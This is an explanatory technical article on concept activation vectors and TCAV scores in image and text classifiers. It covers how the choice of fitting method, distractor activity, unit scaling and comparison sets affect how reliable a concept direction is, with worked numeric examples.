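# How reliable are concept directions learned from human-chosen examples?

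## From a set of examples to a direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the internal activity of a neural network that an analyst takes to stand for a human concept, such as "striped", "red" or "female". The analyst learns the direction from examples chosen by a person, and a different person would choose different ones. For "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and pictures of other things, records how the network responds to each, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups of responses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues at Google Brain introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes later uses, which range from analysing video classifiers to steering the text that language models produce.

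### Layers, activations and directions

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture, outputs a number called the class score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Between the pixels and the scores are several layers of units. Each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier units. For a given picture, the activations of all the units in one layer can serve as the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such points is that layer's activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit, so a layer that keeps a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in every cell has an activation space with 100,352 dimensions.

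A direction in this space specifies which activations to raise and which to lower, and in what proportions. The idea that a direction could correspond to a concept comes largely from earlier work on words. Language models represent each word as a point, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that in some models the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If adding one vector changes the gender of many words, it is natural to call that vector the gender direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions.

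The evidence that networks represent features as directions is mixed. GloVe, a set of word representations, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Many cases support the weak version, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

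One of the survey's cases shows that a classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on how a person defines the concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, using linear classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. The first classifiers tried, for "black piece" against "white piece", reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Classifiers for "my piece" against "your piece", where "my" refers to the player whose turn it is, reached 99% in a layer near the middle of the network.

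### The procedure, with "striped" and "zebra"

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a trained photograph classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The network doesn't need to have a "striped" class. The analyst gathers *n* pictures that show stripes (the concept examples) and *N* pictures to contrast them with (the comparison set). In the simplest case, the comparison set is a random draw of photographs. The analyst then chooses a layer, runs all the pictures through the network and records the activations in that layer. Each picture becomes a point in activation space, labelled by the set it came from.

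The next step is to fit a linear concept classifier, which computes $w \cdot a + b$ for a point $a$. The fitting procedure searches for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make this number positive for the concept examples and negative for the comparison set. Several procedures can be used, and they do not all return the same vector. The classifier's boundary is the set of points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$. For any two points $a$ and $a'$ on the boundary, $w \cdot (a - a') = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to it, and $w$ points to the side of the concept examples. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the CAV, $v$. In a layer with two units, for example, the weights (3, 4) have length 5 and give the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

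So far the analyst has a direction that separates striped pictures from others. Whether the zebra score depends on that direction is a separate matter, and for this Kim and colleagues use a derivative. Write $f(x)$ for the activations that picture $x$ produces in the chosen layer, and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score of class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of the class score at $x$ is

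$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The dot product of $\nabla h_k$ and $v$ measures how fast the zebra score rises or falls as the activations of one zebra photograph move a tiny distance along the "striped" direction. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score changes with each activation separately. The dot product weights each of those rates by the matching component of the CAV $v$ and adds the results.

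A single photograph may be odd, so the procedure repeats this for a whole set $X_k$ of pictures from the class. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of them with positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

Here is the calculation for five invented zebra pictures, in the two-unit layer with the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
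|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 | yes |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| 5 | (1.5, −1.1) | 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so pictures 1 and 5 count equally, although one's sensitivity is a hundred times the other's. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra score, or that they raise the probability of "zebra" by any particular amount. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use a measure that also takes size into account.

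Picture 5 has a sensitivity near zero. If another draw of examples turned the CAV by about three and a half degrees, to (0.55, 0.835), picture 5's sensitivity would become −0.09 and the score would drop to 0.6, while the sensitivities of the other four pictures would keep their signs. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and is what Wenkmann and Garreau expect by chance from a random direction.

On a real network the result can be lopsided. A tutorial for the software library Captum, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, uses 120 striped pictures, 120 random ones and 50 photographs of zebras. It tests three layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, against two different random sets, and all six scores for "striped" come out at 0.98 or 1.0: at least 49 of the 50 zebras had positive sensitivity. (The tutorial averages gradients along a path instead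 of taking the gradient at one point, a small departure from the formula above.)

### Why examples

Older methods for explaining image classifiers mostly assigned importance to pixels. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of one picture that influenced one prediction. People do not usually explain things in pixels, and a map of one picture leaves the viewer to guess what holds for the whole class. Kim and colleagues wanted a single number per class for any concept the user chooses, and they wanted people with little or no training in machine learning to be able to get it. Defining a concept by a set of examples meets both goals, because a user can collect pictures without knowing which activations matter. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or appear in its training data.

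The method also works without changing the network. In a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim said that many models built without considering interpretability were already doing important work, and she doubted that their owners would accept a replacement. She also described a doctor treating diabetic eye disease who already had many hypotheses about what a diagnostic model might be relying on. A method that lets this doctor test her own concepts is more helpful to her than one that discovers concepts by itself. Some concepts are hard to express through examples, however. Kim said that "love", for instance, would be hard to test in an image network.

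A few examples may be enough to learn a concept direction. Kim and colleagues studied the class "dumbbell" using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and found that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture generated to activate the network's dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the weight. The agreement gives some support to that one result, but it doesn't show how far the vector would have moved with 30 other pictures of arms.

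In the same paper, Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV. In a space with 100,352 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate 240 points perfectly, whichever 120 of them are labelled "concept". Perfect separation of the pictures used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the concept examples have anything in common. Accuracy on pictures held back from the fitting is better evidence. Kim and colleagues also refitted each CAV many times and kept only concepts with consistent scores, and they compared TCAV scores with the behaviour of networks trained on captioned pictures, where they could estimate which cue mattered.

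### Four things "reliable" can mean

A direction is *repeatable* if it barely changes when the analyst refits it on another sample of examples from the same source. It is *transferable* if it still separates the concept in examples from another source. It is *aligned* if moving along it changes the concept and little else. It is *used by the network* if the network's output causally depends on it. Papers often fail to distinguish these properties, though a direction can have one and lack another.

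Repeatability is the easiest to get. A single fit can mislead. In one GoogLeNet layer, Kim and colleagues at first obtained high scores for "dotted" on zebras, but the scores did not hold up when they refitted the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau proved for a common type of classifier, under mild conditions, that the variance of the concept activation vector (CAV) falls roughly as 1/*N* when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random pictures, *N*, grows. Doubling the random pictures therefore roughly halves the variance, so an analyst with a large photo collection can make the direction very stable without changing the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise work by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept from different probe datasets can have low cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and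 0 for perpendicular ones.) Stability within one collection is thus weak evidence about another, though low similarity does not prove a failure to transfer, since two quite different vectors can separate the same pictures in a space with so many dimensions.

A vector can also separate the examples well without aligning with the concept's true direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues tested this in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) by adding concepts to images, including a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and extra brightness in X-rays of hands. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they knew the true direction in which the concept moved the activations. They compared the vector from a standard linear classifier with the difference of means, which is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the comparison set. In all 13 convolutional layers of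 the network they examined, the classifier's vector separated the images better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. The classifier's vector also reflected activity that helped separate the images but was unrelated to the timestamp.

A network can have a direction for a concept without using it to recognise a given class. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. The network's CAV for "red" showed no positive association with "triangle", so red had a reasonably clean direction of its own. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, so this class did not depend on the red direction.

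In a second version only triangles could be red, and now "red" had a high score for striped triangles too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not rely on red and that the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle". Their inference is plausible but indirect, because a network could make no errors and still produce a slightly higher output for red triangles. A more direct test would be to change only a shape's colour and see whether the output changes. Still, the case shows that a high TCAV score for a vector labelled "red" need not mean that the network relies on red.

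Anyone who wants to rely on a concept direction therefore faces three questions. How much does the direction depend on the examples a person chose, what the person compared them with, and how the classifier weighs them? How should we judge its sensitivity to borderline examples, on which informed people disagree or hesitate? And when the concept classifier's output for an input differs from a human label, what can we conclude about the classifier, the label or the network?

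## How the fitting method weighs the examples

Two analysts can use the same pictures, comparison set and layer and still get different CAVs. When a layer has many more units than there are pictures, infinitely many planes separate the two sets of activations. Each plane has its own perpendicular, so the CAV depends on which plane the fitting procedure selects. Common procedures either subtract average activations or fit a classifier. In a simple example with no labelling errors, these two methods give directions 45 degrees apart.

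### Subtracting averages

Write $\bar a_C$ for the mean activation of the $n$ concept examples and $\bar a_N$ for the mean of the $N$ comparison inputs. The difference of means is

$$v = \bar a_C - \bar a_N ,$$

which the analyst then divides by its length. The method has no settings to tune. Each concept example counts for $1/n$ of its average and each comparison input for $1/N$.

Pahde and colleagues reach the same vector through a regression. They give each picture $i$ a label $t_i$, which can be 1 for concept examples and 0 for comparison inputs, and predict its activations $a_i$ from that label:

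$$\min_{h,\,c} \sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - c \rVert^2 , \qquad \text{with the solution } h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

The pattern-CAV is the vector $h$. With a yes-or-no label, the best constant $c$ is the mean of the comparison inputs, and the best $h$ is exactly the mean of the concept examples minus the mean of the comparison inputs. The regression form is useful for adding other requirements, such as a penalty that sets most of the vector's entries to zero.

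*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) takes the vector to the mean of the concept examples from the mean of all $n + N$ pictures, rather than from the mean of the non-concept pictures. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so this vector differs from the pattern-CAV only in length, and the two are identical once each is divided by its length. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) gives the FastCAV vector as $N/(n+N)$ times the pattern-CAV, or half of it when the two sets are the same size.

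FastCAV is attractive because it is fast. Schmalwasser and colleagues found it 46 times as fast as a standard classifier on average, and up to 64 times as fast. This speed matters when the analyst refits every concept dozens of times, and when a single layer has more than a million activations, as in a recent image network.

### Fitting a classifier

A classifier runs the regression the other way round and predicts the label from the activations. For the formulas it is convenient to let $t_i$ be +1 for concept examples and −1 for comparison inputs. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors of that prediction plus a penalty on large weights:

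$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i (t_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The analyst sets $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty (also called regularisation). A variant called the lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

Logistic regression turns $w \cdot a_i + b$ into a probability that the picture shows the concept, and makes the observed labels as probable as it can:

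$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The linear support vector machine (SVM) ignores every picture that lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and charges the others in proportion to how far they fall short:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - t_i (w \cdot a_i + b)\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

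According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV software uses a linear SVM by default. If a plane can separate the two sets of examples and the penalty is weak, the SVM finds the widest empty strip between them, which has width $2/\lVert w \rVert$.

These objectives look unrelated to averages, but there is a close link. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ are zero, and for all three methods this gives

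$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i r_i a_i , \qquad \sum_i r_i = 0 .$$

So the classifier's vector is also a weighted sum of the examples, with positive weights for concept examples, negative ones for comparison inputs, and equal totals on each side. In effect, it is a difference of *weighted* means, and the methods differ in the weights $r_i$:

- In ridge regression, $r_i$ is the prediction error, $t_i - w \cdot a_i - b$. (It can even change sign, if the prediction overshoots the label.)
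- In logistic regression, $r_i$ is one minus the predicted probability of the concept for a concept example, and minus that probability for a comparison input.
- In the SVM, $r_i$ is zero for pictures safely on their own side, +1 or −1 for pictures inside the strip or on the wrong side, and something in between for pictures on its edge.

If logistic regression gives a striped picture a probability of 0.99 of being striped, that picture has a weight of 0.01 in the fit. A striped picture with a probability of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4, forty times as much. The classifier's direction therefore depends mainly on the pictures that are hardest to classify.

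### A distractor pulls the classifier away from the concept

Unequal weights do more harm when the hard pictures differ from the easy ones systematically rather than by chance. They often do, because the network's activations also carry information unrelated to the concept. Pahde and colleagues call such activity a distractor. They take the idea from brain-imaging work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues (2014), who warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is.

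Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 responds to stripes and brightness, and unit 2 responds only to brightness. If $s$ is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and $d$ is the brightness, the activations are $(s + d,\, d)$. Here are six invented pictures in which brightness is unrelated to stripes.

| Picture | Striped? | Brightness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
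| A | yes | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | yes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | no | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| E | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The striped pictures have mean (1, 0) and the others have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0). This direction uses only unit 1, so it classifies the pictures poorly. No threshold on unit 1 sorts more than four of the six correctly, because the dark striped picture A scores below the bright plain picture F. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the effect of brightness, so a threshold on the result sorts all six correctly. The SVM with a weak penalty therefore returns the weights (2, −2), which point along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the difference of means.

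An engineer can do the same thing to record a speaker in a noisy aircraft. One microphone picks up the voice and the engine, another picks up only the engine, and subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice. The second microphone is essential for hearing the voice clearly, even though its signal doesn't change when the speaker talks louder. Similarly, unit 2 has a large weight in the best classifier although it doesn't respond to stripes.

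The vector (1, −1) is better for detecting stripes, but (1, 0) is the right one for a derivative meant to measure how the zebra score changes as a picture becomes more striped. Adding stripes to picture D would move its activations from (−2, −2) to (−1, −2), which is a step along (1, 0). A step along (1, −1) corresponds to two units more stripe and one unit less brightness.

The choice of fitting method can reverse the conclusion. If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.3, 1), the conceptual sensitivity is 0.3 with the difference of means and −0.49 with the SVM's unit-length vector. Adding stripes raises this score, so the negative sign is an artefact of the brightness correction. Pahde and colleagues built a similar two-dimensional case in which the network did not respond to the concept. The sensitivity computed from the SVM's vector varied with the angle of the distractor, while the pattern-CAV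 correctly gave zero at every angle.

For the six pictures, the ridge regression solution points along $(1,\, -16/(16 + \lambda))$, so its direction turns as the penalty $\lambda$ changes. The last two columns of this table give the range of scores along that direction.

| Penalty λ | Direction | Angle from (1, 0) | Striped pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 1 | 0 |
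| 4 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 16 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 144 | (1, −0.1) | 6° | −0.8 to 2.8 | −1.8 to 1.8 |

As the penalty grows, the direction moves towards the concept and the two groups start to overlap. At λ = 16 the pictures still have nearly equal weights. Picture A has 1.06, B has 0.94 and C has 0.82, and the weights of F, E and D mirror them. The slightly larger weights on the dark striped picture and the bright plain one are enough to turn the vector by 27 degrees, because brightness varies much more than stripes in these pictures.

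Pahde and colleagues proved a general version. Let the concept act along (1, 0), let the distractor act along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$ with variance 1, and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each unit. Among weight vectors of the form $(1, w_2)$, all of which keep the same average gap between the two groups, the scatter within the groups is smallest at

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau \cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau} .$$

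For the same gap, less scatter gives a higher expected likelihood in logistic regression and, for large enough samples, a wider expected strip in an SVM, so both methods favour this vector. At 45 degrees and with almost no noise, $w_2$ is −1, as with the six pictures. At 0 or 90 degrees, $w_2$ is zero because the distractor affects only one of the two units, so subtracting unit 2 would not reduce the scatter. Heavy independent noise also moves $w_2$ towards zero, because unit 2 is then a poor measure of the distractor in unit 1.

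### Units with large activations

Even without a distractor, a classifier's vector can point away from the concept's direction because some units have larger activations than others. Suppose that the concept raises two units equally, that the noise in both is the same, and that the difference of means and an unpenalised logistic regression both point along (1, 1). If the first unit's activations are then multiplied by ten, the difference of means becomes (10, 1), which matches how the concept changes the new activations. Logistic regression returns (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the old weight on the first unit gives the same predictions. The angle between the two vectors is 79 degrees. Pahde and colleagues prove the result for any scaling factor.

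This matters for TCAV because rescaling a unit also rescales the gradient by the inverse factor. If the gradient was (2, −1), it becomes (0.2, −1). Without normalizing the concept vectors to length one, both methods originally gave a sensitivity of 1. After the rescaling, the difference of means still gives 2 − 1 = 1, but logistic regression gives 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, even though the network behaves as it did before. Bringing all activations to a common scale before fitting can reduce the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say this step is often skipped. In their experiments, it brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of means.

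### What happens in trained networks

Two-unit examples show that a gap is possible. Its size in practice depends on how much distracting activity real layers contain. Pahde and colleagues measured the gap on three collections in which they controlled the concept. Two are the skin photographs (25,331 pictures from ISIC2019, with timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures) and the hand X-rays (12,611 pictures, with 20% of one age group brightened). For the third, they generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes. Each class is defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts are chosen at random.

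Alignment is the average cosine similarity between a CAV and the true direction, which is the change in a picture's activations when the concept is added. Separation is the chance that a random picture with the concept scores higher along the CAV than a random picture without it. In VGG16 and six other convolutional networks, CAVs from classifiers had better separation, while CAVs from the difference of means had better alignment. Units with more variable activations also contributed more to the classifiers' error, as expected from the scaling argument.

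The comparison arguably favours the difference of means. The true direction is itself a difference of activations, and the difference of means estimates its average almost by construction when the concept is added at random. A sensitivity test needs this same average, since it measures how the output responds when the concept is added. The better performance of the difference of means is therefore unsurprising, and the result is best read as a measurement of how far classifiers differ from that average.

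The artificial birds provide a check that does not use the cosine. Each class depends on one part, so the network has to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from the neutral 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores for the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. The classifiers' scores understated the dependence, although most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on held-back pictures. High accuracy on such pictures therefore guards against a meaningless CAV but not a misdirected one. In a third network, ResNet18, all the methods gave perfect scores, so the choice of method doesn't always matter.

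Pahde and colleagues also used the CAVs to repair networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp. They trained each network further with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along the CAV, then tested it on skin pictures that all carried a timestamp. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty reduces the network's sensitivity to something other than the timestamp. The table shows the accuracy on those pictures. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different design from the other three networks.

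| Network | No repair | Ridge | SVM | Logistic | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| ViT | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In VGG16 the difference is large, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only two percentage points. In ResNet50 and the vision transformer, logistic regression did almost as well as the difference of means, and the small gap was not statistically significant. Results for real artefacts were weaker still. When the team tried to remove the networks' reliance on sticking plasters that happened to be in some photographs, all the methods had nearly the same accuracy. The evidence supports a consistent advantage in alignment for the difference of means, but the practical benefit varies widely between networks.

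Pahde and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by adding more and more pictures without a timestamp to the concept examples. The classifiers' vectors deteriorated quickly, but the difference of means hardly changed. If a fraction $p$ of the concept examples are really ordinary comparison pictures, the mean of the concept set moves to $(1-p)\,\bar a_C + p\,\bar a_N$, so the difference becomes $(1-p)(\bar a_C - \bar a_N)$, which is shorter but has the same direction. This holds only when the mislabelled pictures are typical of the comparison set. If they share some feature of their own, they will turn the vector towards it.

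### When the methods agree

Some papers nevertheless report that the choice of method makes little difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV gives similar vectors to an SVM and similar conclusions in TCAV, and they set out conditions under which the two are identical. Their argument goes through Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classifier whose vector is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} (\bar a_C - \bar a_N) ,$$

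where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two sets, a table of how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the step that subtracts distractors. If all units vary equally and independently, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and there is nothing to subtract, so the discriminant and the difference of means coincide.

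The step from there to the SVM uses an older result that an SVM's vector equals the discriminant computed only from the pictures on the edge of the strip. In layers with far more units than pictures, most pictures lie on that edge, and Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed this in modern networks. They call the assumptions strong. The assumptions fail for the six pictures above, because brightness moves both units together, and for real layers in which a few distractors affect many units.

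The choice of concepts may partly explain why the comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues came out so much closer than the one by Pahde and colleagues. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared 60 pictures of everyday concepts with 60 random photographs. The timestamp that Pahde and colleagues studied is a small addition to skin pictures that vary in many other ways, so a classifier has more unrelated variation to subtract.

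Strong regularisation also makes the methods give similar directions. Schnoor and colleagues show that when λ is large and the two sets are equal in size, ridge regression approaches half the pattern-CAV, apart from a factor that depends on the penalty. They need equal sizes because their version has no offset $b$. Without an offset, 50 concept examples and 5,000 random pictures would give a vector dominated by the mean of the random pictures, with the concept contributing about 1% of the weight. With an offset, the sets can differ in size. Under a very strong penalty the predictions are almost constant, so every picture in a set has the same error and therefore the same weight, and the vector reduces to a difference of ordinary means. The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, and to an SVM with sets of equal size.

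Wenkmann and Garreau make a different claim, about variance. They write that the methods show "broadly similar stabilization trends", meaning that each method's vector settles at about the same rate as the number of random pictures grows. Vectors that settle at the same rate can still settle in different directions. With unlimited pictures like the six above, the difference of means would settle at (1, 0) and a lightly penalised classifier at (1, −1), which are 45 degrees apart.

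For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance exactly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar a_C - \bar a_N) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{N} ,$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets. The formula needs only independent draws and no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Take a unit whose activation has variance 4 in both sets. With 50 pictures in each, its entry in the vector has variance 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.40. Raising the random pictures to 5,000 lowers the variance to 0.0808 and the standard deviation to 0.28. A hundred times as many random pictures remove less than a third of the uncertainty, because the term for the 50 concept examples stays.

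Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/*N* law omits that term, so it describes how repeatable the vector is for one given set of concept examples. The full formula also covers a fresh draw of concept examples from the same source. Neither covers pictures that a person selects by judgement, because those choices are not independent draws. The full formula will probably understate the differences between people.

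### Choosing a method

The choice of fitting method should depend on what the CAV is for. A classifier is better for detecting the concept in new pictures, and its settings should be tuned on held-back pictures. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which score an input on a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. These models need accurate scores, and they are not harmed by a vector that tilts away from the concept's true direction.

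The difference of means is the better default for measuring sensitivity, changing activations or removing a shortcut. It estimates how activations change with the concept, has no penalty to tune, and takes very little computation. An analyst who uses a classifier for these purposes should at least rescale the activations and report λ, since changing the penalty alone moved the vector by almost 40 degrees in the ridge example. Computing both vectors and comparing their TCAV scores also takes little computation. If the scores disagree, the classifier is probably correcting for something, and both scores need a closer look.

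The difference of means, however, includes every average difference between the concept examples and the comparison set, so it ignores a distractor only if the distractor is equally common in both. Suppose the three striped pictures were also one unit brighter than the others on average. Their mean would be (2, 1) and the difference of means would point 27 degrees away from the concept, while the classifier would stay at (1, −1). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, run into this problem when a timestamp or watermark is more common in one class than in another. The pattern-CAV then mixes the watermark with whatever distinguishes the classes, so they compute it from pictures of a single class.

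## What the concept is compared with

A CAV represents the difference between two sets of inputs, so it depends on the comparison set as much as on the concept examples. If the comparison pictures are redrawn at random from the same collection, the vector shifts by chance, and larger draws reduce that shift. Using a different kind of comparison picture changes what the vector represents, and adding more pictures of that kind doesn't undo the change. The label "striped" describes only the concept examples, so readers can't tell from the label what those examples were compared with.

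### Chance variation

Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed, because people have to find and label them. A concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, has about 50 examples on average, while random pictures cost almost nothing. Their theorem therefore lets only the number of random inputs, $N$, grow. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights it states that

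$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma) ,$$

where $w_N$ is the vector fitted with $N$ random inputs and $w_\infty$ is the vector it settles on. For large $N$, the scatter of $w_N$ around $w_\infty$ is roughly normal with covariance $\Sigma/N$, which gives the 1/*N* law. Conceptual sensitivity is a dot product with this vector, so its variance falls at the same rate. (The variance of the TCAV score can level off instead, because the score counts signs.)

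The theorem assumes that the fitted vector settles on some limit, and describes the scatter around it. It also requires the random inputs to lie on all sides of the average concept example in activation space. An identity in the proof shows where the limit lies. Rearranged, it reads

$$w_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\,(\bar a_C - \tilde a), \qquad \tilde a = \frac{E[\,a\, e^{w_\infty \cdot a}\,]}{E[\,e^{w_\infty \cdot a}\,]} ,$$

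where $E$ is the average over the whole population that supplies the random inputs. The CAV thus ends up pointing from $\tilde a$, a weighted mean of that population, to the mean of the concept examples. The weights are largest for the comparison inputs that most resemble the concept, as one would expect from a classifier that depends mainly on the hardest cases. If the analyst draws from another population, $\tilde a$ changes and the vector settles somewhere else, however large $N$ is.

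To test the 1/*N* rate, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs, each on a new draw from a pool that ranged from 1,000 inputs (for pictures) to 50,000 (for texts). They added up the variances of the vector's entries, and repeated the procedure ten times. This total variance fell roughly as $a/N + b$ in all four settings they tested, which were photographs, film reviews, census records used to predict income, and models that combine pictures and text. The table gives their fits for one layer ("layer2") of the image classifier ResNet-50, averaged over the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", with the values that each curve implies. Hinge loss is the loss function of the SVM.

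| Method | Fitted variance | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.871 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 77 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.498 | 6 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.735 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 683 |

With logistic regression, the first hundred random pictures remove most of the variance. Going from 100 to 300 lowers it by less than a third, whereas it would fall by two thirds if it were proportional to 1/*N*. With hinge loss, almost all of the variance from 100 pictures onwards is a constant that doesn't depend on *N*, so adding random pictures barely reduces it.

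### The constant term

The constant is puzzling because the theory doesn't include one. For the difference of means, the variance from the random inputs is exactly proportional to 1/*N*, so the constant of 0.0106 probably comes from fitting a curve to noisy estimates. The constants for the two classifiers are 9 and 46 times as large. The three methods rank in the same order in an early layer of a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, where the constants are practically zero for the difference of means, 0.121 for logistic regression and 0.215 for hinge loss.

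The following explanations of the classifiers' behavior are inferences. The theorem concerns a limit in which random inputs outnumber the concept examples so heavily that the classifier gives even a concept example a probability close to zero. With at most 300 random pictures, and more units in the layer than pictures, the experiment is far from that limit, and the variance may at first fall more slowly than 1/*N*. In that case the apparent floor would keep falling at larger *N*. For hinge loss, the fitting method may also contribute. The usual software uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes the examples in random order and stops near the minimum, so two fits to identical pictures can differ. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the random starting point hardly mattered for their income network. That makes this explanation less likely for logistic regression, but their check did not cover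 hinge loss on photographs.

Comparing the methods also requires vectors of the same length. Doubling a vector quadruples its variance without turning it at all. Wenkmann and Garreau define variability on the fitted weights as they stand, which leaves open whether they rescaled the vectors before comparing methods. (They did try different scalings of the *activations* in the income network. That changed the amount of variance but not the downward trend.)

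The vectors appear to have been rescaled to length one. The total variance of such vectors cannot exceed 1, and at *N* = 10 the table shows values slightly below 1 for three methods that otherwise have no common scale. A few of the fits for the income data slightly exceed 1 there, so this evidence is not conclusive. If the vectors do have length one, the average cosine similarity between two refits is one minus the variance, which at *N* = 300 gives 0.87 for logistic regression, 0.50 for hinge loss and 0.97 for the difference of means. If they don't, the table still shows that variance falls as *N* grows within each method, but it doesn't support a ranking between methods, and the paper's advice to prefer the difference of means for stability would need another argument.

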